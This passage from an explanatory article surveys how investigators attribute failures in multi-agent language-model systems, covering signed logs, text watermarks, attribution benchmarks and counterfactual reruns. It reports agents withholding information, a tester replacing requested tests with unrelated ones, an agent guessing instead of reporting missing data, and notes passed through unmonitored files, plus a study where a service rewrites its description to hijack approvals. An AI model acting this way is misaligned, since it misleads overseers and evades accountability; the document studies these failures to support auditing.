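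Investigators can still check whether agents followed explicit rules. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that some systems could replace replay with a direct comparison between the log and a written specification, and that a court could inspect the log of a voting machine. In the invoice case, software could confirm that two yes votes preceded the payment and that the agents voted in the right order. It could also replay the vote-counting program, which is deterministic. Whether the checking agent should have noticed the forgery remains a matter of judgment. AUDITA tries to extend PeerReview's protection against false accusation to "graded semantic responsibility", but that requires a way to grade what the messages meant, which PeerReview did not need.

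Signed logs can therefore prove who sent what, and in what order within each log, but only for what the system logged. The paper on conferences requires an entry only for actions in a chosen class, such as tool calls, file writes or messages, so the choice of class determines what the log can prove. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists unauthorized channels and incomplete capture of messages between agents among the threats to such evidence. If two agents left notes for each other in an unmonitored file, their signed logs would be valid but omit the notes.

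Language-model conversations can branch, for instance when a user regenerates an answer and continues from the new one. PeerReview would treat a log with two branches as proof of cheating. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying transcripts, keeps a hash chain along each branch so that a legitimate retry doesn't look like tampering.

### What a signature shows about an agent

PeerReview assumes that each node has a key tied to a unique identifier, because otherwise a node exposed as faulty could return under a new name. For a language-model agent, the key belongs to the software around the model, so a valid signature on "I vote yes" shows that the vote came from whoever controlled that software. It doesn't show which model or instructions produced the vote, unless the signed record includes them. If copies of an agent share a key, the signature also doesn't show which copy voted.

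A signature also does not show that the agent had the right to vote. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, tested this gap in three systems that let agents find each other and exchange work. In each harmful run, a legitimate participant misused something it controlled. For example, a service might change its own description so that a coordinator chooses it as the source of a payment's approval status. The service's credentials would be genuine and its messages valid, but it would have no authority over the approval. Liu and colleagues point out that the credentials in all three systems prove origin or access, not business authorization.

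The researchers then gave a language model the records of the harmful runs and asked it to name the culprit. They scored its answers from 0 to 100, penalizing both missed culprits and false accusations. With each system's ordinary records, the model scored 69.0 for BCS, which has a central coordinator, 20.0 for A2A, where agents deal with each other directly, and 0.0 for ANP, an open network. When the researchers added records linking the choice of each participant to the delivery of its message, the agent that relied on the message and the final effect, the scores rose to 92.6 for BCS, 100.0 for A2A and 93.9 for ANP.

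The central coordinator gave investigators a large advantage at first, but the advantage disappeared once the other systems had the same kinds of links. Even BCS scored only 11.1 in the cases that depended on identity. Its records showed that a service belonged to the session, but did not clearly show how it was chosen or whether it was authorized for the role. Several of the researchers work at Ant Group, which develops BCS. An orchestrator set the permitted paths between agents in all three conditions, so the experiment is better evidence about record-keeping than about peers who organize their own work.

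### Records split between companies

Another company may hold some of the records needed to trace an error between peers. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that each administrator can observe only the machines in their own domain, and that administrators who work for competitors may be reluctant to share what they see.

Suppose an outside vendor runs the lookup agent. With signed messages, the company can prove that the vendor's agent reported "supplier on file, no problems". But the vendor has the log entry that shows which account number the agent retrieved, and may refuse to release it because the log also contains other customers' data or because the entry would embarrass the vendor.

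A vendor that signs a hash of its log commits itself to the contents without revealing them. If the vendor later hands over the entries, by choice or under a legal duty, the company can check that nobody has changed them. If the vendor refuses, the company can prove that an entry exists but not what it contains.

PeerReview suggests that in systems spanning several organizations, each organization could act as a witness for its partners. This is harder with language-model agents, whose prompts are often full of sensitive information. A witness has to see the inputs to replay them, but Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving sensitive information out of the part of the system that witnesses check. Leaving out the prompts would remove much of the evidence.

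Companies also delete logs on different schedules. PeerReview recommends keeping entries for months because proof of a fault can surface late. If the company keeps its records for a year and the vendor for 30 days, an investigator who starts after six weeks may have every message the two exchanged but be unable to find out what the lookup agent had read.

### Tracing authorship when only the text survives

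Sometimes no log survives, for example when someone has pasted a report by several agents into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put evidence of authorship into the text itself. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and picking one. The method shifts these probabilities slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key. The shifts did not significantly affect the models' accuracy in two tests of mathematical reasoning.

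An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the finished text and measures how well each agent's pattern fits. Where the fit changes sharply, the auditor marks a boundary between two agents. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, assigned only 19% to 32% correctly from the text alone. Both models are old, but any reader would find the task hard if the agents write alike.

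Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names help to find the agent at fault, using transcripts of failed runs in which that agent was already known. Three existing methods named the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases with complete transcripts, in at most 4% without the agents' names, and in 22% to 24% with names recovered from the hidden patterns.

The method works only if every agent's operator installed it beforehand and the auditor has the keys. Heavy rewriting erases the pattern, and Nian and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. The method recovers the order of passages in the text but not who sent messages to whom, so working out a system's structure still requires a trace.

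Identifying an agent by the pattern in its writing would be little use for the forged invoice, because the agents produced only a payment and a few votes, which are much too short to carry a pattern. The method suits long reports better, but it identifies the agent that wrote the words, which may not be the one that introduced the mistake. If a research agent invents a figure and an editing agent rewrites the paragraph, the paragraph containing the figure will carry the editing agent's pattern.

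## Finding the faulty agent and step in a trace

After gathering and ordering the records, an investigator can begin failure attribution, the search for the faulty agent and step. Researchers test methods for this on benchmarks, which are collections of failed runs with the faulty step already marked. A method's accuracy is the share of runs in which it picks the marked step, or at least the marked agent. Most methods use language models because a trace can exceed a hundred steps and a company may have thousands of traces.

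Accuracy has risen considerably since 2025, but programs still pick the wrong step in about half of short runs and most long ones when the failures occurred naturally. Traces are hard to read, and the question is ambiguous because "where it went wrong" can mean two different steps.

### Two definitions of the faulty step

The older definition comes from Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 2025. It asks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this out formally. One agent acts at each step of a run *τ*, and *Z*(*τ*) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let *τ*⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step *i* and the later steps had unfolded from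 there. The decisive error is

*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

and the faulty agent is the one that acted at step *i*\*. Several steps may pass the test, in which case the earliest counts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different target for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which no continuation could have avoided the failure:

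*t*\* = min { *t* : every feasible continuation of steps 1 to *t* fails }

In one example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors misses it. The invention is the decisive error, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. The system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error, so that step is the point of no return.

The phrase "every feasible continuation" is hard to apply to language models because their outputs vary. An agent with a bad plan might abandon it at the next step for no obvious reason, so on a strict reading few runs become hopeless before something irreversible happens, such as a payment. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a threshold instead. They restarted coding agents many times from points along the agents' failed runs, and set the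 point of no return where the upper confidence limit on the chance of success dropped to 15% and stayed there. TraceElephant's annotators had to judge from the trace when failure had become inevitable.

Chen and colleagues also apply a rule that isn't in their formula. They blame a later agent for an earlier agent's mistake only if the later agent was explicitly responsible for checking and correcting such mistakes. This rule and the formula can lead to different agents being blamed, because the rule depends on the agents' assigned responsibilities and the formula depends on what could still have happened.

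Repairing the decisive error removes the source of this failure, while repairing the point of no return strengthens a safeguard that might also stop other agents' mistakes. Both definitions can be unfair as a basis for blame. Blaming the agent that made the decisive error excuses a careless checker whenever another agent erred earlier, and the agent at the point of no return may have acted late and had little reason to be suspicious.

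### The forged invoice under each definition

In the orchestrated version, a warning from either subagent would have led the orchestrator to refuse the payment. The lookup agent made the decisive error, because its report came first and correcting it would have saved the 40,000 euros. The point of no return is the orchestrator's approval, because the orchestrator could have refused until then.

Both findings can change, so the same seven-line log can support a finding against any of the three agents. In the log, the orchestrator asked the lookup agent only to confirm that the supplier was on file. If a fuller instruction would have produced a warning, the earliest correctable step was the orchestrator's assignment, and the decisive error was the orchestrator's rather than the lookup agent's. The other finding can change under the rule about roles. If the orchestrator's instructions told it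 only to weigh the two reports, it had no explicit duty to inspect the invoice, and the last agent that had such a duty and missed its chance was the checking agent.

In the peer version, all three agents voted yes when two votes were enough. If an investigator changes any one vote to no and holds the other two fixed, the money still goes out. No single correction reverses the outcome, so the run has no decisive error. The harm is overdetermined, meaning it would still have happened if any one of its causes had been absent. The run does have a point of no return, which is the second yes vote, cast by the checking agent, because until then the checking and payment agents could together have stopped the payment.

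| Target | Orchestrated version | Peer version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | Lookup agent's clean report | None, if the other votes stay fixed |
| Point of no return | Orchestrator's approval | Checking agent's yes vote |

Holding the other votes fixed assumes that changing one vote would not change the others. The payment agent received the checking agent's vote before casting its own, so a no from the checking agent might have led it to vote no as well. In that case, the checking agent's vote would pass the test for a decisive error. Liao and colleagues' definition lets later steps change, but the trace contains only what the payment agent did after seeing a yes.

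### Methods that read the trace

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trace and ask it for the faulty agent and step. Another is to reveal the trace one step at a time, ask after each step whether the failure began there, and stop at the first yes. With this second method, the model must judge each step before seeing its consequences. For example, the lookup agent's "no problems" looks harmless until the payment turns out to be wrong.

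In binary search, the model chooses which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left. Programmers have long used binary search to find bugs, and it works well when they can test whether the program is still correct at the midpoint. A model reading a trace has no such test, so it can only guess, and one wrong guess removes the faulty step from the rest of the search.

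Other methods first work out which steps depended on which. Liao and colleagues' EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces backward through the information that each step used. It then follows those links forward, and a language model labels where an error entered, spread, changed or was corrected. EMFA also searches separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an action that isn't working. Each search yields at most two candidate steps. A model then assesses, without rerunning the system, whether a minimal repair to each candidate would have prevented the failure.

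For the forged invoice, EMFA would work back from the payment to the approval, then to the two reports, and from each report to whatever the subagent had read. If nobody kept the supplier record that the lookup agent retrieved, EMFA could go no further back than that agent's report.

When several repairs seem likely to have worked, EMFA uses fixed principles to choose between them. Its screening rules already cover disputes such as whether the author of a plan or the agent that carried it out is responsible. These rules are sensible, but they are conventions about blame. A company using such a tool should know which conventions the tool's developers chose, because the output looks like a purely causal finding.

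The remaining approach is to train a model specifically for attribution. *AgenTracer* made training examples by replaying failed runs with corrections and by inserting faults, then trained a fairly small model (eight billion parameters) on them. Liao and colleagues compared the approaches on Who&When, using both their own tests and published figures. Who&When's "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, the orchestrated system with the two ledgers, and average about 29 calls to a language model. The "algorithm-generated" runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team for each task automatically, and average about ten calls.

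| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole trace at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

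In the shorter runs, the three simple methods found the right step less often than random choice did. The original scores for Who&When were similarly low. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the right agent in 51.1% to 54.3% of cases and the right step in 12.5% to 13.5%.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models do far better with no special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the algorithm-generated runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the hand-crafted ones. EMFA, which used GPT-4o, scored slightly lower on both sets. Better models have therefore helped at least as much as better methods. The comparison is rough because the hand-crafted test seems to be small.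 Its scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests 28 runs, and Opus 4.8's lead over EMFA would then be about two runs.

Naming the agent remains much easier than naming the step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 35.7%. In a long run the same agent acts many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The agent's name may be enough for a company to work out which vendor to call, but an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the step, and so does anyone deciding whether the agent had enough information at the time to avoid the error.

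### What happens when the inputs are missing

Who&When's traces contain each agent's output but not the input it received. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, developers could not reliably identify the fault from the outputs alone. To build TraceElephant, they placed software between each system and its language model to record every request and response. They also kept the agents' configurations, each system's code, and a working copy of the environment for reruns.

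They collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed: 91 by Magentic-One, 85 by Captain-Agent and 44 by SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts they treated as separate components. Three experienced developers marked the faulty component and step. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed. Even with complete records and plenty of time, the experts disagreed fairly often at first. A method's "accuracy" on this benchmark is its agreement with their eventual consensus.

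The most accurate method that only read the traces was a program that could open the input and output of any step it chose. It named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs, its accuracy fell to 56% for the agent and 19% for the step. Also removing the configurations and system design lowered it to 54% and 17%. A company that keeps only its agents' outputs could lose a similar share of its accuracy in finding the faulty step. The tests used GPT-4o, so the absolute figures are dated. The loss from missing inputs is more likely to persist, because a better model still can't read inputs that weren't saved.

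In those tests the program also had the correct answer to the task, or the test results for coding tasks. Without that information, it found the right agent in 59.1% of runs and the right step in 26.1%. The investigator of the forged invoice has similar information, because the company already knows that it should have refused the payment, but someone auditing a report with an undetected error would not. Letting the program rerun parts of the run to check suspected errors raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

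Agents that dealt with the outside world, by browsing websites or editing code, accounted for roughly half of the failures. Orchestrators and planners accounted for 18% to 29%, depending on the system. One might expect a higher share, because the definition blames whichever agent missed the last chance to recover, and an orchestrator usually sees every result before the run ends. The rule about explicit responsibility probably explains part of the difference, since an orchestrator that wasn't told to verify its subagents' work isn't blamed for passing on their errors.

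For Magentic-One, the method found late errors much more often than early ones. It found the faulty step 8% of the time when the annotators had placed the fault in the first third of the run, compared with 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early error, such as splitting the task badly or giving a job to the wrong agent, may not show until later work fails. A late error more often leaves concrete signs nearby, such as two conflicting pieces of evidence.

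Magentic-One's failures were also concentrated in the early steps, where its orchestrator plans and assigns the work, so the method was least accurate where faults were most common. These faults were hard to find because a bad plan looks reasonable until something depends on it, not because records were missing. The trace contained everything the orchestrator had read, as well as its opening plan.

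### Planted errors are easier to find

Labeling natural failures takes a lot of work, so researchers also create failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the 2025 benchmark, contains 12,326 of them. Its developers replayed the opening of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. Because they inserted the error themselves, they know which step is faulty without relying on an annotator's judgment. Developers of attribution tools also generate training data. *StepFinder* (2026) used a language model to rewrite each failed run with a different line of reasoning and a different root cause, producing more than 4,000 examples.

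Tools trained on planted errors can reach high scores. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each step by the words and word fragments it contains, and trains a simple model to rank the faulty step above the others in the same run. The model found the faulty step in 90.9% of Who&When Pro's text runs, but in 27.1% of TraceElephant's natural failures after training on other TraceElephant runs.

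Part of the gap comes from differences in the size and structure of the datasets. TraceElephant has far fewer runs to train on, and its runs are longer, with about 27 candidate steps each compared with about six in Who&When Pro. Always naming the last step is right 49.4% of the time on Who&When Pro and 2.3% of the time on TraceElephant. But the planted errors themselves are also recognizable, which contributes to the gap.

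Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a classifier that scores each step by its wording, without seeing the task or any other step, so it can't detect when an agent contradicts something it wrote earlier. It still identified the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent, and in 95.2% of runs of another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, identified the error in 58.8% of ALFAgent runs.

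ALFAgent had an even simpler giveaway. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error because of how the developers had inserted it. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored almost 100%. When they added plausible reasoning after the error without changing the error itself, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, fell by 4 and 9 points.

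On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, a similar word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Some of the difference arises because the planted errors were mostly in different kinds of task from the natural ones. Buyers still have reason to ask vendors whether their accuracy figures come from natural or planted failures.

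Similar caution applies to a finding by Zheng and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of small language models. The probes located the faulty step much better than the models' own answers did. For one model, Qwen 7B, the probe was right in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated runs, against 14.3% for the best prompting method. They conclude that the models encode the answer but fail to express it. They may be right, but the probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not, so the probes may also have learned what faulty steps in this benchmark tend to look like.

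The scoring method also matters, especially when several agents may be at fault, because partial credit can make blaming every agent look almost as accurate as analyzing the trace. In Aegis, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, the task is to identify the full set of faulty agents. With partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent was correct 1.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was correct 20.7% of the time.

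### Whether the marked step made a difference

All of these accuracy figures assume that the marked step is the right one. For natural failures, the mark is someone's opinion about how the run would have gone with that step corrected. To check such opinions, Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the earliest mistake in 47 failed runs of a coding agent, then used restarts to compare the agent's chance of success just before and just after the marked step.

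In 107 of 162 cases (66%), the chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Only seven marks were at the step where it fell most. The models GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for only three of 57 runs. Ten of the 57 were successful runs included as decoys, and GPT-6.1 Sol marked a mistake in eight of them. A human software engineer was much less likely to see mistakes in successful runs, but the chance of success also did not fall at five of the ten human marks that the researchers tested.

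A successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent later repaired, and the models were instructed to find the earliest mistake, which may not be the most damaging one. The study also covered only single agents, not groups. But it shows that the first step that looks wrong can be far from the step that caused the task to fail. An investigator who gets a step number from a model, or from a colleague who has read the trace, should test it before accepting it.

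### Structure and type of failure

A company also can't tell from a step number what sort of repair it needs. MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, has 14 types in three groups: failures of individual agents to follow their specification, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), MAST draws on more than 1,600 traces and indicates that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. In the forged invoice case, if a lookup agent saw a mismatched account number and left it out of its report, it would be withholding information, which is a type of misalignment between agents. If a checking agent looked only at the arithmetic, that would be a failure of verification.

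Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, asked whether a system's structure predicts which types of failure occur. They analysed 851 natural traces that already had MAST labels and two sets of runs they generated themselves. The controlled runs used one codebase for all four structures, so only the connections between agents and the pattern of repetition varied. The other set had planted faults. The last column of the table gives the share of controlled runs in which their tool, MAScope, recognized the structure from the trace.

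| Structure | Typical failures | Natural traces | Structure recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered (a chain of stages) | Agents withhold or ignore information | 256 | 87.3% |
| Centralized | Faulty verification | 165 | 89.2% |
| Shared message pool | Departures from the specification, inconsistency, actions that don't match the reasoning | 430 | 56.9% |
| Decentralized | Agents step outside their roles or wait for each other | 0 | 72.5% |

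In one natural run with a shared message pool, agents were building a file transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them as correct. Each of the last messages makes sense as a reply to the one before it, so a reader can find the fault only by comparing them with the reviewer's request, which the tester could read in the pool.

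The statistical link between structure and failure type is very strong in the natural traces (χ² = 409.9, *p* = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰). The cause is less certain because each structure comes from a single system. The layered traces are all from ChatDev, the centralized ones from Magentic, and the shared-pool ones from MetaGPT. The differences could come from the structures, or from those three products and the tasks people gave them. Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern in the sets they made themselves, which is some evidence that structure contributes to the differences.

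MAScope uses the link in two stages. It first infers from the messages which agents directed, informed or corrected which others, and assigns the system one of the four structures. A language model then receives the trace, the name of the structure, a short description of how such systems tend to fail, and the rate of each MAST type in earlier traces with that structure. It uses these to classify whether each of the 14 types of failure occurred.

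The researchers scored the results with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, and gives rare failure types the same weight as common ones. Telling a small model, gpt-mini, the true structure raised its score from 0.173 to 0.350. With the structure MAScope inferred, it scored 0.346. The larger gpt-5.4 gained much less, from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because it could already infer the structure from the trace. The headline gain may come from knowing the failure rates as well as the structure, since a model that knows which failures are common can score better without understanding the run any better. MAScope identifies only the types of failure, so an investigator still has to find the agent and the step.

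### How little of the evidence concerns peers

None of the 851 natural traces comes from a decentralized system, so the description of how peers fail rests entirely on 102 controlled runs and 507 runs with planted faults. The types of failure in those runs partly reflect which faults the researchers chose to plant. In the full planted set, more than half of which is decentralized, information about structure raised scores only slightly, from 0.304 to 0.321 for gpt-mini and from 0.320 to 0.356 for gpt-5.4.

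The other benchmarks also provide little evidence about failures among peers. Who&When and TraceElephant draw their multi-agent runs from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent, which both have a component in charge. Who&When Pro does include 445 runs of Debate, in which agents argue over an answer. After training only on other systems, RecordRoute found the planted error in 85.2% of these runs, compared with 62.5% of the Magentic-One runs. These scores are weak evidence about natural failures in either structure, because all the errors were planted and RecordRoute works by recognizing wording, so the higher Debate score doesn't establish that faults among peers are easier to locate.

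The definitions are also harder to apply to peer-to-peer systems. Both TraceElephant and Liao and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, which gives every run a single order. In 597 of the runs that Duan and colleagues used, several agents acted within the same numbered step, and RecordRoute had to learn from the agent's name as well as the number. The actions of agents on separate machines may have no common order. Suppose a payment needs approval from two peers, and both approve it before either has received the other's message. Correcting either approval would have stopped the payment, and neither came first. Software that selects the earliest step will name whichever approval the merged log lists first, so an investigator should check whether the two were concurrent before accepting its answer.

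## Testing causes by rerunning and dividing responsibility

A step picked out from a trace is only a suspected cause. To test it, an investigator can rerun the case with that step corrected and see whether the harm still happens. Like a drug trial, this test needs a comparison group.

The investigator restores the system to its state just before the suspected step, including each agent's context and any files and databases the agents could read. They then make one change, such as replacing the lookup agent's "no problems" with a warning that the account numbers differ, and let the system continue by itself. They repeat this many times, because a language model may act differently on each run. They also need the same number of reruns with nothing changed, since some of those will turn out well by luck.

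Suppose an investigator does this for the orchestrated version of the forged invoice example. In every run, the orchestrator receives the two subagents' reports, either as recorded or with one corrected, and decides again. A dummy payment tool records whether the company would have paid.

| Reports given to the orchestrator | Runs that paid the forged invoice |
|---|---|
| Both as recorded | 40 of 50 (80%) |
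| Lookup agent's report corrected | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Checking agent's report corrected | 10 of 50 (20%) |

In the original case, any warning would have stopped the payment. This orchestrator occasionally pays despite a warning, and it sometimes refuses to pay when both reports are clean.

Correcting the lookup agent lowers the failure rate by 70 percentage points, and correcting the checking agent lowers it by 60. Chance can't plausibly explain either drop. With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 67% to 89% with neither agent corrected, 4% to 21% with the lookup agent corrected, and 11% to 33% with the checking agent corrected. The last two intervals overlap, so we can't conclude from these runs that the lookup agent's report mattered more than the checking agent's.

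The drops of 70 and 60 points add up to 130, more than the original failure rate of 80%, so they can't be the two agents' shares of the blame. One warning is usually enough to stop the payment, so either correction alone would prevent most of the failures, and those failures are counted twice. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a failure happens only if two steps both go wrong, so correcting either one always prevents it. The two effects then add up to about two failures, although only one happened. Conversely, if either of two mistakes would be enough to cause the harm, correcting only one changes nothing, and the drops add up to zero.

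### What existing tools rerun

Several tools automate parts of this procedure, but many leave out the comparison group. *AgenTracer* used reruns to label its training data. A language model that knew the right answer to the task proposed a small correction to the first step of a failed run, and the system continued from there. If the run still failed, the model tried the second step, and so on until a run succeeded. The step corrected in that run was labeled the decisive error. The published algorithm runs each correction only once, so it can mislabel a harmless step if the run happens to succeed by chance.

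*CausalFlow* (2026) has a similar weakness. It counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If one in five unchanged reruns succeeds, as in the invoice case, a harmless step tested with five replacements would be counted as responsible 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, a tool that runs the whole task 20 more times without corrections and ranks each action from the original run by how often it recurs in failures compared with successes. On the Who&When benchmark, it named the right agent in 57.6% of cases and the right action in 29.4%, taking an average of 105 minutes per case. Because the ranking measures correlation, an action can rank high without causing the failure. In the invoice case, every failed run contains a call to the payment tool and no successful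 run does, so that call would rank high even though it only carries out the decision.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, intervenes in failed runs. It divides a run into trials, each starting when the orchestrator makes a new plan. For each trial, it uses a language model to generate a hypothesis about what went wrong and edit either the plan or an instruction to a subagent. It then runs the system from that point three times. A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit and still made little progress, and as inconclusive in most other cases, often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

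The edited runs succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on tasks for Magentic-One and 49% of the time on mathematics problems in another framework. In one set of 99 trials, 16 guesses were validated, 21 refuted, 5 partly validated and 57 inconclusive. In one inconclusive trial, the edited instruction told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits to the orchestrator's messages solved three previously inconclusive cases.

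Because DoVer edits only the orchestrator's messages, every repair it finds changes the orchestrator's behaviour. A successful repair doesn't show that the orchestrator was at fault, since a very explicit instruction can make up for an error-prone subagent. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure, which is one reason they doubt that a failure always has a single responsible step. In one run, the orchestrator told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

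*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds the missing placebo comparison. The researchers collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed at back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds. A second model read each failed run and chose one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its own original action, the placebo. Replacements chosen by Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo. When the researchers replayed random steps with nothing changed, 27.7% of the continuations still succeeded, and a test without a placebo would wrongly attribute such successes to the replacement action.

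In one of the runs, the agent had sent a customer a missing or incomplete email about compensation. Most of the models rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order, after which three continuations succeeded, compared with none under the placebo. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, and this proposed repair did harm, since none of its continuations succeeded while three of the five placebo runs did.

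The repairs at steps 34 and 43 both worked, so a successful repair shows where someone could have prevented the failure, which may not be where it began. In the forged invoice example, an instruction to phone the supplier would probably stop the payment every time, whichever agent had missed the forgery. Reruns may also do little to help a tool match human labels more accurately, and on TraceElephant they added only three points to accuracy.

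### Randomness and changed surroundings

A rerun may also not reproduce the original failure, even if the investigator changes nothing. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks. Restarting the task reproduced the same failure 68.0% of the time. Replaying the recorded steps up to the fault and running live from there raised this to 80.8%. Luan and colleagues had set the model's temperature, which controls how much its choices vary, to zero. Shah notes that hosted models still vary at that setting, partly because the arithmetic depends on how many requests the provider processes together.

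Successful runs are just as unstable. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. An investigator who corrects a step and sees the outcome change once has therefore learned very little. A rerun may also succeed without the fault being fixed. One failed task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents couldn't extract the weather records. On a rerun with no changes, they still didn't have the records but gave the accepted answer, 30%, while admitting that they had relied on general historical patterns.

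Restoring a system's state is harder than it looks because the saved state can leave out something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The test used a fixed program and no language model. The five copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and including it removed all the differences.

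The copies have to be compared with the original run, because comparing them only with each other would have suggested that the replay was exact. The differences did not change the final outcome in any of the 24 states, so checking outcomes alone would also have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that no measured rate of agreement between replays and original runs was reported for any of the rerun methods they examined, including DoVer.

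Conditions outside the system can also change. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia's servers answered the original request but rejected the same request during the replay because there had been too many requests. In the invoice case, a clerk may have corrected the supplier database since the loss, so the investigator would need the database as it was that morning. The investigator also has to use a copy of the payment tool so that the rerun doesn't send another 40,000 euros.

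Even with everything restored, a correction may contradict the rest of the system's state. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they had written to a database. They then independently varied whether the agent's record contained a success or an error message and whether the database contained the change. When the change was missing, agents finished the task 28% of the time with a success message and 45% with an error message. When the change was present, the rates were 49% and 38%. So if the lookup agent had also marked the supplier as "verified" in the database, an investigator who corrected only its report would be testing how the orchestrator handles conflicting information. To test the effect of the lookup agent's mistake, they would need to correct the report and remove the mark.

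### Reruns with peers

In a peer-to-peer system, an investigator has to decide whether the other agents may react to a correction. If the investigator changes the lookup agent's vote to no and keeps the other votes as recorded, the rerun tests whether changing that vote alone changes the result. If the other agents can respond, the rerun also includes the vote's influence on them. Both tests are legitimate, and the investigator should report which one they ran.

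When later agents are allowed to react, every decision after the changed step gets another chance to come out differently, so changing a harmless early step can appear to prevent the failure. Comparing the change with a placebo at the same step controls for this. Shah instead blames the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference. This resembles the point of no return and can be unfair to late agents in the same way. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a third approach, C3, for cooperating agents. C3 fixes everything before one agent's decision, tries alternative messages from that agent alone, and compares the results.

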